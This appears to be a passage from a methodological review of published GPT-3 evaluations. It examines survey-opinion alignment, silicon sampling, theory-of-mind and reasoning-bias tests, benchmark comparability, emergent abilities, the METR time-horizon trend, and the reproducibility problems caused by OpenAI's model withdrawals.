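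Narrowing alone can lower this score a lot. Suppose the public splits 40, 35 and 25 percent over three ordered options. A model that puts all its probability on the most popular option scores 0.58, but a model that gives each option a third regardless of the question scores 0.93. That may be why ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, has the highest score of all nine models for every group in the table. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned what people think.

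Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99 percent of its probability to one option, such as approval of Joe Biden. To test whether the model had collapsed to some group's most common view, they adjusted the human answers to be similarly concentrated on the most common ones. After this adjustment, the model matched liberals and moderates on contentious topics. Someone who looked only at the model's top answers would conclude that it represented Democrats very well, even though it missed most of the disagreement among them.

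The liberal tilt also varied by topic. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives. The group that best matched a model overall was also its best match on 56 percent of topics for davinci, 41 percent for text-davinci-001 and 58 percent for text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 was therefore about as consistent as davinci, but it best matched different groups.

The groups whose opinions were closest to the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were liberal, well educated and well paid, and they partly resemble the raters described in the InstructGPT paper. The researchers don't conclude that the raters' opinions caused the shift, since OpenAI hadn't published who the raters were for the models it served. They also don't regard the models as having opinions. They repeated the analysis with other prompt formats and orders of options, and they warn that multiple-choice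 answers may not predict what a model writes in a conversation.

### Using GPT-3 in place of survey respondents

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) reached a much more favourable conclusion about GPT-3 and public opinion. They proposed that social scientists could use it to simulate survey respondents, a method they call silicon sampling. They describe the model as the 175-billion-parameter one OpenAI released in 2020, which fits davinci. Their prompts also suit a base model, because each is first-person text for the model to continue.

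One prompt introduces its writer as conservative, a strong Republican, white, male, upper-class and young. It ends where this person would list four words that describe supporters of the Democratic Party. The model continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The researchers wrote a backstory like this for each real participant in an earlier survey, so they could compare the model's lists with the participants' lists.

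They then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists without knowing which were human. The judges attributed 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of the model's lists to a person, a difference small enough to be chance. In two further studies, on voting and answers to closed questions, the simulated respondents showed the same relationships between background, attitudes and behaviour as the real ones.

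The backstories are meant to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet aren't a representative sample. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ is a backstory, the researchers estimate

$$P(V) = \sum_B P_{\text{model}}(V\mid B)\,P_{\text{survey}}(B)$$

Suppose 60 percent of young voters and 40 percent of older voters support a candidate. If young people wrote 80 percent of the training text, the model by itself would estimate support at 56 percent. If young people make up 40 percent of voters, silicon sampling corrects the estimate to 48 percent.

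This works only if the model gives answers in the right proportions for each backstory, so the choice of variant matters. A sharpened model might give the more common answer in each group 99 percent of the time. The same calculation would then put support at 40 percent, with almost no disagreement within either group. A result from davinci is therefore weak evidence that the method works with text-davinci-003.

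Santurkar and colleagues ran a similar test by telling the models which group to represent. They used 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, tried three ways of describing the group and kept the best one for each question. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the models still matched some groups better than others. Text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model, had the smallest differences between groups, so base models aren't always the better choice for simulation.

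The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Argyle and colleagues gave the model several facts about each person and asked about American party politics, a subject on which a few facts predict a lot. They recommend simulated samples only in that area, as a way to explore hypotheses before paying for human samples. Santurkar and colleagues supplied one fact and asked about many subjects. The evidence supports the claim that a 2020 GPT-3 model, probably davinci, could reproduce patterns in American political surveys when given detailed backstories, but not the broader claim that "GPT-3" in general can replace human respondents.

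Research on later models has also found too little variety. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) reports that alignment training reduces the diversity of concepts in language models. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a task in which people list words that begin with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible number of words on average, but none matched the full range of human answers, and neither did combinations of models.

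### What does Sam think is in the bag?

The results of Kosinski's tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people know and believe, depend heavily on both the model variant and the version of the paper. In one kind of task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. A model passes if it predicts that the person with the bag expects chocolate and that John will look for the cat in the basket.

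Readers have cited several different sets of results from Kosinski's work. The table shows the percentage of 40 tasks that each model solved. The third row gives Kosinski's findings as other researchers reported them in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*.

| Version | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 preprint | 70 | 93 | Not tested | Not tested |
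| Later 2023 revision | 70 | 90 | Not tested | 95 |
| Figures cited by the other article | 10 | 35 | 35 | 90 |
| February 2024 revision | 5 | 20 | 20 | 75 |

In the first version of his paper, Kosinski compared text-davinci-003's performance on false-belief tasks with that of nine-year-old children. In the 2024 revision, the model did worse than the average three-year-old. The final version, published in November 2024, kept the revision's figures, with text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo each solving 20 percent of the tasks and GPT-4 solving 75 percent.

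Kosinski reports that reviewers asked for changes to the stories, which lowered text-davinci-003's score from 90 to 60 percent. He then added control stories in which the person is not mistaken, for example because John watches Mark move the cat or Mark phones to tell him. With these included, the score fell to 20 percent. A model that had merely learned that people in such stories are always wrong would pass the original tasks and fail the controls.

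The scoring also became stricter. A model originally had to answer six prompts correctly to solve a task, and later it had to answer 16. If a model answered each prompt correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would solve 53 percent of tasks under the first rule and 19 percent under the second:

$$0.9^{6} = 0.53 \qquad\qquad 0.9^{16} = 0.19$$

A model that solves 20 percent of the tasks can therefore give the right answer more than a fifth of the time. The stricter scoring rule also makes the comparison with children doubtful, because Kosinski notes that studies of children typically use a more lenient one. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95 to 75 percent, so a model could still solve most of the tasks under the stricter rule.

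The data in the 2023 preprint can't separate what the models learned in pretraining from what they learned in instruction tuning, though its title suggests that theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged", as a by-product of better language skills. All six GPT-3 models in the study had names ending in 001, 002 or 003, and none was the base model davinci. In the preprint's first version, the score rose from about 30 percent for text-davinci-001 to 70 percent for text-davinci-002, but OpenAI had also replaced the base model between the two.

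Model size is unlikely to explain Kosinski's theory-of-mind results, because he lists all three text-davinci models at 175 billion parameters, and their scores in the first preprint ranged from about 30 to 93 percent. *Making sense of transformer success* nevertheless interprets the results as an effect of size, with no theory of mind in models below 100 billion parameters, a three-year-old's level in GPT-3.5 and a seven-year-old's in GPT-4.

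In Kosinski's favour, assistants who didn't know his hypothesis wrote new stories, so the models couldn't simply repeat familiar ones. He also shuffled the words of the stories to check whether word counts alone gave away the answers, and text-davinci-003 solved only 11 percent of the shuffled cat stories. The final data best support the conclusion that GPT-4 solved most of these tasks and text-davinci-003 did not, even though text-davinci-003 had solved almost all of the easier versions.

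### Small changes to the stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, found weaknesses in text-davinci-003 before Kosinski added the controls. He altered the popcorn and cat stories so that the person should no longer make the mistake. The table shows the probability that the model still gave to the mistaken answer, first for prompts about what the person believed and then for indirect prompts about what Sam loves eating or where someone will look.

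| Change to the story | Asked about belief (%) | Asked indirectly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 | 36 |
| Sam can't read | 98 | 78 |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97 | 81 |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87 | 63 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94 | 90 |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97 | 74 |
| Mark tells John he is going to move the cat | 97 | 94 |
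| The prompt asks about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 | 54 |

When asked about belief, the model gave the wrong answer an average probability of 95 percent. The average fell to 71 percent when the question was indirect, so the model's confidence depended heavily on the wording. These eight stories can't be used to measure calibration error, because Ullman chose them to expose failures.

Even an extra space in the prompt could change the model's answer. Ullman first reported that the model also failed the indirect question about the transparent bag, but he later found that his prompt had contained an extra space before one sentence. Without that space, the model no longer favoured chocolate and gave popcorn, the right answer, a probability of 58 percent.

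Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average score. He compares the model to a machine that gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right but fails on 213 × 261. It would score over 99 percent, but it has clearly not learned to multiply.

Kosinski replies that Ullman picked two of the 40 tasks, and that examples of failure don't show how often a model fails. He also points out that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency, just as a poor child might fail an intelligence test by not knowing the word "regatta". Kosinski and Ullman both have a point. Measuring how often a model succeeds requires a fair sample of tasks, but a few good counterexamples can refute the claim that it has learned a general rule. Kosinski's own controls later provided such a sample, and text-davinci-003 did badly on it.

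In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time and concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which spelling out such implications removed many of the errors on Ullman's stories. This supports Kosinski's point about transparency, but it explains less well the errors on the stories about the trusted friend and about Mark, who needs no special knowledge of containers to remember moving the cat.

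Ullman tested only text-davinci-003, though he expected weaker models to fail as well. His results don't apply to GPT-4. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compares GPT models with 1,907 people and reports that GPT-4 matched or beat them at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. GPT-4 did poorly at recognising tactless remarks, which the study attributes to reluctance to commit to a conclusion rather than a failure of inference. Instruction tuning could have caused that caution, as it may have caused InstructGPT's hedging, but testing this would require a comparison with GPT-4's base model.

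Researchers still disagree about what passing a theory-of-mind test means. Replying to Kosinski's final paper in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for tests that rule out simpler explanations such as associative learning, as researchers do with animals. A better score for a later variant can't rule out those explanations.

### Errors that came and went

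In some psychological tests, a more capable variant can look worse. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) used problems designed to suggest a wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people answer that the camera costs $0.40, but the correct answer is $0.20. Psychologists call the tempting answer intuitive and treat it as a sign that the person didn't stop to work out the problem.

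The researchers wrote 150 new problems of three types and also gave them to human participants. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer.

| Respondent | Correct | Intuitive but wrong | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| text-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

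Smaller GPT-3 models mostly gave answers that made little sense. The model labelled "GPT-3-curie" gave intuitive answers 21 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 percent for the davinci models. It also got 15 percent of the problems right, three times as many as text-davinci-003, but nearly all of those were of one type, which a model can solve by repeating the number that appears most often. Accuracy alone would therefore make text-davinci-003 look less capable than curie, when it had in fact become capable enough to give the intuitive wrong answer.

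Part of the difference arose because ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, while text-davinci-003 answered in a few words. Telling text-davinci-003 to use algebra reduced its intuitive errors from 80 to 29 percent, although much of its algebra was wrong. But when the researchers told ChatGPT to give only the shortest possible answer, the GPT-3.5 version did about as well as before, and the GPT-4 version still got 88 percent right. So the two ChatGPT models didn't avoid intuitive errors just by writing more.

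Exposure to similar problems could be another cause. With two solved examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003's score on one type of problem rose from 2 to 92 percent. On the type with the potato and the camera, it needed about 30 examples to get from 0 to 78 percent. ChatGPT's training data may have included enough such problems for it to answer them without working them out.

This explanation is weaker for a second test, which used questions with a false assumption, such as where a whale's gills are. These questions vary much more, so practice on a few would help less. Text-davinci-003 accepted the assumption 72 percent of the time and rejected it 18 percent of the time. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 rejected it 74 percent of the time, compared with only 26 percent for people. Telling text-davinci-003 to check for invalid assumptions tripled its share of correct answers to 54 percent, so it could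 often identify the false assumption but usually didn't without that instruction.

Hagendorff and colleagues consider RLHF as a cause of the change, but they write that OpenAI had used it since text-davinci-002. According to OpenAI, its use began with text-davinci-003. Even with the later date, RLHF alone doesn't explain the change, because text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO and still gave intuitive answers 80 percent of the time. Something else in ChatGPT's training must have contributed, perhaps the conversations in which OpenAI's trainers played both the user and the assistant.

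The researchers use words like "intuition" only for convenience and don't claim that the models think as people do. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) say in the full title of a related version, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, that the biases disappeared in GPT-4. This fits the data better than saying they disappeared in ChatGPT as a whole, because the GPT-3.5 version still made intuitive errors on 15 percent of the problems. For GPT-3, the results show that the davinci models usually gave the tempting answer when nothing in the prompt encouraged them to work the problem out, which is a narrower finding than "GPT-3 has human-like intuition."

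## When can two published GPT-3 results be compared?

Ouyang and colleagues report an F1 score of 64.3 for "GPT-3" on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Ye and colleagues report about 89 for text-davinci-003, which many papers of the time also called GPT-3. A survey that listed both scores under "GPT-3" would show the model improving by almost 25 points between 2022 and 2023.

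Ye and colleagues' other results explain part of this gap, because they also tested davinci, and they tested both variants with and without solved examples. The table shows the difference between the two published scores in three steps.

| Test | F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues: 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, no examples | 64.3 | |
| Ye and colleagues: davinci, no examples | 52 | −12 |
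| Ye and colleagues: davinci, three examples | 79 | +27 |
| Ye and colleagues: text-davinci-003, three examples | 89 | +10 |

If the examples are added first, they account for 27 points and the variant for 10. If the variant is changed first, it accounts for 14 points and the examples for 23. The effect of the variant therefore depends on how many examples are in the prompt, so there is no single correct way to divide the 37-point gap.

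The drop of 12 points in the first step is harder to explain, because both teams were nominally testing the same model without examples. It could come from the prompt, the scoring, the choice of test questions or the date:

- **Prompt:** Ye and colleagues seem to have tested davinci with only one prompt. As HELM showed, changing the examples can move davinci's score on a reading test by more than 12 points.
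- **Scoring:** Both papers report F1, but a tester still has to decide where davinci's answer ends and which replies count as saying that a question has no answer.
- **Test questions:** Ye and colleagues gave davinci only 100 questions, so its score has a standard error of up to 5 points. Chance could explain some of the drop but probably not all of it.
- **Date:** The tests were about a year apart. There is no good evidence that OpenAI changed davinci in that time, but outsiders couldn't check.

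The published scores don't show how much each of these contributed. Adding 12 points to Ye and colleagues' scores wouldn't correct for them, because with solved examples in the prompt, their score for davinci is already 9 points higher than Ouyang and colleagues' score for GPT-3.

GPT-3 results are easier to compare when they come from the same model, tested on the same benchmark with the same examples. For instance, two teams tested text-davinci-002 on MultiArith with the same eight examples and got almost the same scores.

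### Curves drawn through several models

A chart of scores against model size compares many results at once. It shows the effect of size only if the models are otherwise alike.

The best-known charts of this kind are in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a chart, the score stays near chance and then rises sharply.

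The 2020 GPT-3 paper lists eight base models. OpenAI trained all eight on the same amount of text, so training computation grows with model size, by about 1,400-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Comparing results across these eight models comes as close as any comparison in the GPT-3 family to showing the effect of size alone.

Other GPT-3 entries in the paper are harder to match to a specific model. A table of emergent abilities lists least-to-most prompting, which splits a problem into simpler ones, and zero-shot chain-of-thought reasoning under a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ training operations, the figures for the 2020 base model. But the least-to-most paper's GSM8K result came from code-davinci-002, and the largest gain from the zero-shot prompt "Let's think step by step" came from text-davinci-002. OpenAI didn't disclose how much computation it used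 to train either model.

The scores on the charts also depend on how the models were tested. Given one solved example, GPT-3 stays at chance at every size on WiC, the word-meaning test. Wei and colleagues note in a footnote that with more examples it scored about 55 percent on the development questions, though not on the test questions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3 also stays at chance, while the largest model in Google DeepMind's Gopher family scores more than 20 points above it. This comparison puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because TruthfulQA was built from questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong.

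On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a Google PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, even though the PaLM model took slightly less computation to train. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale is not the only factor, and mention the quality of the training data as another.

### Does the jump come from the models or the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many sharp jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, then

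$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L} \qquad\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

Here is a made-up example with answers of five tokens:

| Model | Each token right (%) | Whole answer right (%) | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Second smallest | 50 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Second largest | 70 | 17 | 1.5 |
| Largest | 90 | 59 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, but accuracy seems to rise suddenly at the end. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, the smallest model would have a 78 percent chance of scoring zero, even though it can sometimes answer correctly.

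Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy rose sharply with model size, but the number of token edits needed to correct the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

Earlier results fit this explanation. If accuracy is $p^L$, longer answers should need a better model. GPT-3 starts to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, but four- or five-digit numbers only at 175 billion.

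It's unclear which models Schaeffer and colleagues tested. They call the models "InstructGPT/GPT-3" and give four sizes, 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Those sizes would fit either the base models ada, babbage, curie and davinci, or text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and one of the text-davinci models. If the largest was text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003, it had a different base from the other three.

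This uncertainty doesn't affect their main argument, because they scored the same outputs in two ways and only one produced a jump. But it weakens the claim that performance improves smoothly with size, because the largest model may differ from the others in more than size. The API also offered no 13-billion-parameter model, so the curve has no point between 6.7 and 175 billion, the range in which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports the largest improvement in arithmetic.

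The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell steadily while accuracy was still near chance. But on three tasks with written answers, the jump in performance remained when they used scores that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions further evidence of emergence with continuous scores. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not ruled out emergent abilities and claim only that some reported cases appear to be products of the scoring.

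### A 2023 model at a 2020 date

A different kind of trend plots ability against release date, and the most influential example includes a GPT-3 point measured on another model. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated how long a task can be before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50 percent. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They measured a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and fitted this curve for each model:

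$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\,\beta\big)$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50 percent. Across 12 leading models released from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

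OpenAI had withdrawn davinci by the time of the study, so Kwa and colleagues tested davinci-002 and plotted the result at GPT-3's 2020 release date. They did the same for GPT-3.5, using gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. They explain in a footnote that these were the closest models available, and that OpenAI advertised them as performing equally well.

That is a reasonable choice, but it assumes that the two models perform equally well on these tasks. Davinci-002 is a 2023 model, and its training text extends 16 months past the date at which it is plotted. Newer data could have made it better than davinci at software tasks, while a smaller network could have made it worse.

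Davinci-002's estimated horizon is about 9 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for GPT-2. The estimate depends on 66 very short tasks, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Davinci-002 succeeded on 65 percent of these and on none of the longer tasks. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice, with a 25 percent chance of guessing correctly, which the fitted curve does not account for. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

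The format of the longer tasks was also a poor fit for davinci-002. A model had to run commands by writing them between special tags, and in one published example davinci-002 ignored this format even after a reminder. Like davinci's unscorable answers, a base model's score of zero partly reflects how well it follows instructions. The original davinci would probably have failed in the same way.

How much could the substitution change the trend? If the GPT-3 point moves up or down by $\Delta y$ doublings, the slope of a least-squares line changes by

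$$\Delta\text{slope} = \frac{x_{\text{GPT-3}}-\bar{x}}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2}\,\Delta y$$

where the $x_j$ are the models' release dates and $\bar{x}$ is their average. GPT-3 came out about 3.1 years before the average date, and the sum is about 43, so one doubling changes the slope by about 0.07 doublings per year. The fitted slope is 1.76.

| True horizon of the original davinci | Doubling time of the trend |
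|---|---|
| 4.5 seconds | About 199 days |
| 9 seconds, as plotted | 207 days |
| 18 seconds | About 216 days |

A twofold error would therefore change the doubling time by only 8 or 9 days, well within the confidence interval. The substitution matters much more for statements about GPT-3 itself, because the 9 seconds was measured on davinci-002 and is only an estimate for the model released in 2020.

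Kwa and colleagues ran several checks that indirectly test the GPT-3 point. In one, they repeatedly drew random samples of the models and refitted the trend. If each sample contained 12 draws with replacement, about 35 percent of samples would have left out GPT-3. They also fitted a trend to models from 2023 onwards, using only the longer tasks, and got a doubling time of 172 days. They considered the difference from 207 days within the margin of error.

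In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. It didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because they would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. It combined their old values with the new ones. The doubling time for the whole period was about 196 days, the same as with the earlier estimates for a larger set of models.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both fits use the same three early points. In the original 12-model fit, those points contributed about 70 percent of the sum in the formula above, so they strongly influenced the slope. For models since 2023, where the new estimates don't rely on old values, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days.

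METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a further correction in March 2026, which fixed a mistake in the curve fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, finds a kink in the relationship between task length and difficulty at 2 to 30 minutes. A horizon of a few seconds and one of several hours may therefore not be on quite the same scale.

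### Which claims can a closed model support?

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with research on closed models, which users can access only through a company's service.

The model behind a name can change or disappear. For example, accuracy at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

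A service may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator as well as a language model. Any of these can change the output, and an outsider can't tell which part produced a result.

Restricted information is a problem because researchers often need more than a model's text output. Suppose a story says that someone forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A researcher may want to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if it would write neither. To find out, the researcher needs access to the probabilities of words they choose themselves.

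GPT-3 partly avoids two of these problems. Michaelov and colleagues note that OpenAI served the original GPT-3 without a larger system around it, and they know of only one other closed model that gave users the probabilities of chosen tokens. This access let researchers measure the opinions of GPT-3 models from the probabilities of survey options. However, Meta's researchers suspected that OpenAI had added safety controls to davinci, and they had no way to check.

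Versioning is the largest problem for GPT-3. A fixed name such as text-davinci-002 is safer than an alias, and the matching MultiArith scores suggest that this model stayed much the same between the two tests. But OpenAI has withdrawn it, so nobody can retest it to settle a disagreement.

How serious these problems are depends on the claim. The table applies the framework to three claims about GPT-3 models.

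| Claim | Kind of claim | Can the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT-3 model wrote descriptions of political parties' supporters that judges took for human about as often as real ones | Existence proof | Yes |
| Code-davinci-002 is better than text-davinci-003 on BIG-Bench Hard | Model comparison | Yes for the published runs, but nobody can repeat them |
| Training on code taught the GPT-3.5 models to reason step by step | Explanation of behaviour | No, because OpenAI didn't disclose what else changed |

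An existence proof requires only that one system did something once, so it holds even if the exact variant is uncertain. But researchers easily go from saying "this model passed the test" to saying "GPT-3 has theory of mind". Under Michaelov and colleagues' checklist for authors, attributing a capacity to a model is a general claim and needs stronger evidence.

The model comparison is more reliable than the framework might suggest. The two variants have fixed names, and the gap between their results is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, though it might not hold with other prompts. The explanation for the gap is the hardest to verify, because repeating the tests would not provide the information about training that only OpenAI has.

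### Isolating one training step

Researchers can study the effects of training steps more reliably with open models whose developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each step. Michaelov and colleagues list the OLMo family among the most open models because its developers also release the training data and code.

OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, has separate checkpoints for the base model and for the later training stages, which are SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the final model would measure the combined effect of DPO and reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a researcher has to compare the final model with the DPO checkpoint.

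The researcher should give both checkpoints the same questions and prompts and keep every answer. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right before reinforcement learning and 720 after it. If 60 answers changed from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, the standard error of the improvement is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{1000}\sqrt{100-0.4} \approx 0.010$$

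where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of answers that improved and got worse. The improvement is 2 points with a standard error of 1. If the researcher knew only the two totals and treated them as separate samples, the standard error would be 2 points, and the result would look like noise.

With open checkpoints, researchers could also check directly whether an alignment tax like InstructGPT's comes from lost knowledge or from a change in format. They would test the base and SFT models with written answers and with fixed options, each with and without solved examples.

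One benchmark is not enough, because a training step can raise one score and lower another, as instruction tuning did in Qwen2.5-Coder.

We can't learn from open checkpoints what OpenAI did to a particular GPT-3 model. The training methods also differ. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning relies heavily on answers that a program can check, while OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with reward models fitted to human preferences. But if the same training step had the same effect in several open model families, that step would become a more plausible explanation for a similar change in GPT-3.

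### What a paper has to report

The checklist by Michaelov and colleagues covers whether a paper makes general claims about a model, whether others can obtain the identical system, and whether the available information is enough for the kind of claim being made. Applying it to a test of a GPT-3 model requires specific details. Each detail in the table would have prevented or settled a problem with a published result.

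| Detail to report | Problem that it would have prevented or settled |
|---|---|
| Full API name of every model | A curve labelled "InstructGPT/GPT-3" could include several different variants |
| Dates of the tests, and the snapshot behind any alias | "gpt-3.5-turbo" referred to different models at different times |
| Complete prompts, including spaces and solved examples | An extra space changed text-davinci-003's answer about a transparent bag |
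| Temperature, length limit and rule for ending an answer | One Codex-S score appears as both 37.7 and 32.2 percent |
| Scoring rule, including any correction for length | GPT-3's MultiRC "accuracy" is 30.5 in one place and 74.2 in another |
| Share of unscorable answers and how they were counted | Code-davinci-002 scored 0 percent on the LSAT, where guessing would give 20 |
| Which test questions were used, and how many | Davinci's 100 laptop reviews may have been easier than the full set |

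Papers should also publish the model's outputs, with token probabilities where the service provides them, so that other researchers can score the answers differently without access to the model. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query Google's LaMDA, but BIG-Bench had made its outputs available, so they could rescore multiple-choice tasks on which its performance seemed to jump. The jumps disappeared when they replaced the usual right-or-wrong score with the Brier score. For a two-way question, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

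## Can the published GPT-3 results still be reproduced?

Nobody can now reproduce the published GPT-3 results in the strict sense of running the same test on the same model, because OpenAI has withdrawn every text-generating model in the family and has not released their weights. Researchers can still check some results in other ways, but what a check can show depends heavily on what the original team saved.

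### The withdrawals

The table combines dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* with those of Microsoft, which retired the models on its Azure cloud on a separate schedule.

| Models | OpenAI's announcement | End of access at OpenAI | End of access on Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-001, code-cushman-001 | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 14 June 2024 (code-cushman-001 only) |
| code-davinci-002 | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 for the public, then 4 January 2024 | 14 June 2024 |
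| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | 14 June 2024 |
| text-davinci-001 | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | Not listed |
| text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | 14 June 2024 |
| babbage-002, davinci-002 | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 | 27 January 2025 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 | Scheduled for 11 November 2025 |
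| Fine-tuned babbage-002 and davinci-002 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | Not listed |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (last snapshot) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | Scheduled for 11 November 2025 |

OpenAI lists code-davinci-002 twice. The second date is probably when access ended for the researchers who were allowed to keep using it, but OpenAI doesn't explain the entry.

According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*, Azure customers who had deployed the older models before 6 July 2023 could keep them until June 2024. They could have tested davinci for five months after OpenAI withdrew it, and code-davinci-002 for almost 15 months after its public shutdown. The two scheduled Azure dates come from an earlier Microsoft list, and Microsoft may have changed them.

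A model may keep working after its announced shutdown date. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user recorded that another model still answered four days after its listed shutdown. There is fairly good evidence that the September 2026 withdrawals took place. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported on 7 October that the models were no longer available, and the tracking site endoflife.date lists babbage-002 and davinci-002 as ended.

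The evidence for the fine-tuned versions is less direct. By November, OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that it shut them down in October as planned. OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown, but it doesn't offer this for any GPT-3 model in particular.

Publishing the weights would solve the problem, since anyone with enough computing power could then run the model. But according to Fortune (2025), the gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were OpenAI's first language models with open weights since GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. OpenAI has not released text-davinci-003 either, although a user asked it to in *Request*, a forum post from April 2026, arguing that the model no longer had any commercial value.

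### The protest over Codex

OpenAI gave Codex users three days' notice that it was discontinuing the model. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (AI Snake Oil, 2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that language models had become research infrastructure and that OpenAI wasn't maintaining it responsibly. If a researcher gets a different result with a newer model, they argued, nobody can tell whether the cause is the new model or a flaw in the original paper.

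To estimate how many papers were affected, they searched the preprint site arXiv for computer science papers written after August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract, and found 96. They considered this an undercount because it left out unfinished papers and those published elsewhere. The search would also have missed papers that used code-davinci-002 for ordinary English without naming Codex in the abstract. But a paper can mention Codex without testing it, so the search supports "about a hundred" better than the "hundreds" of papers they refer to later.

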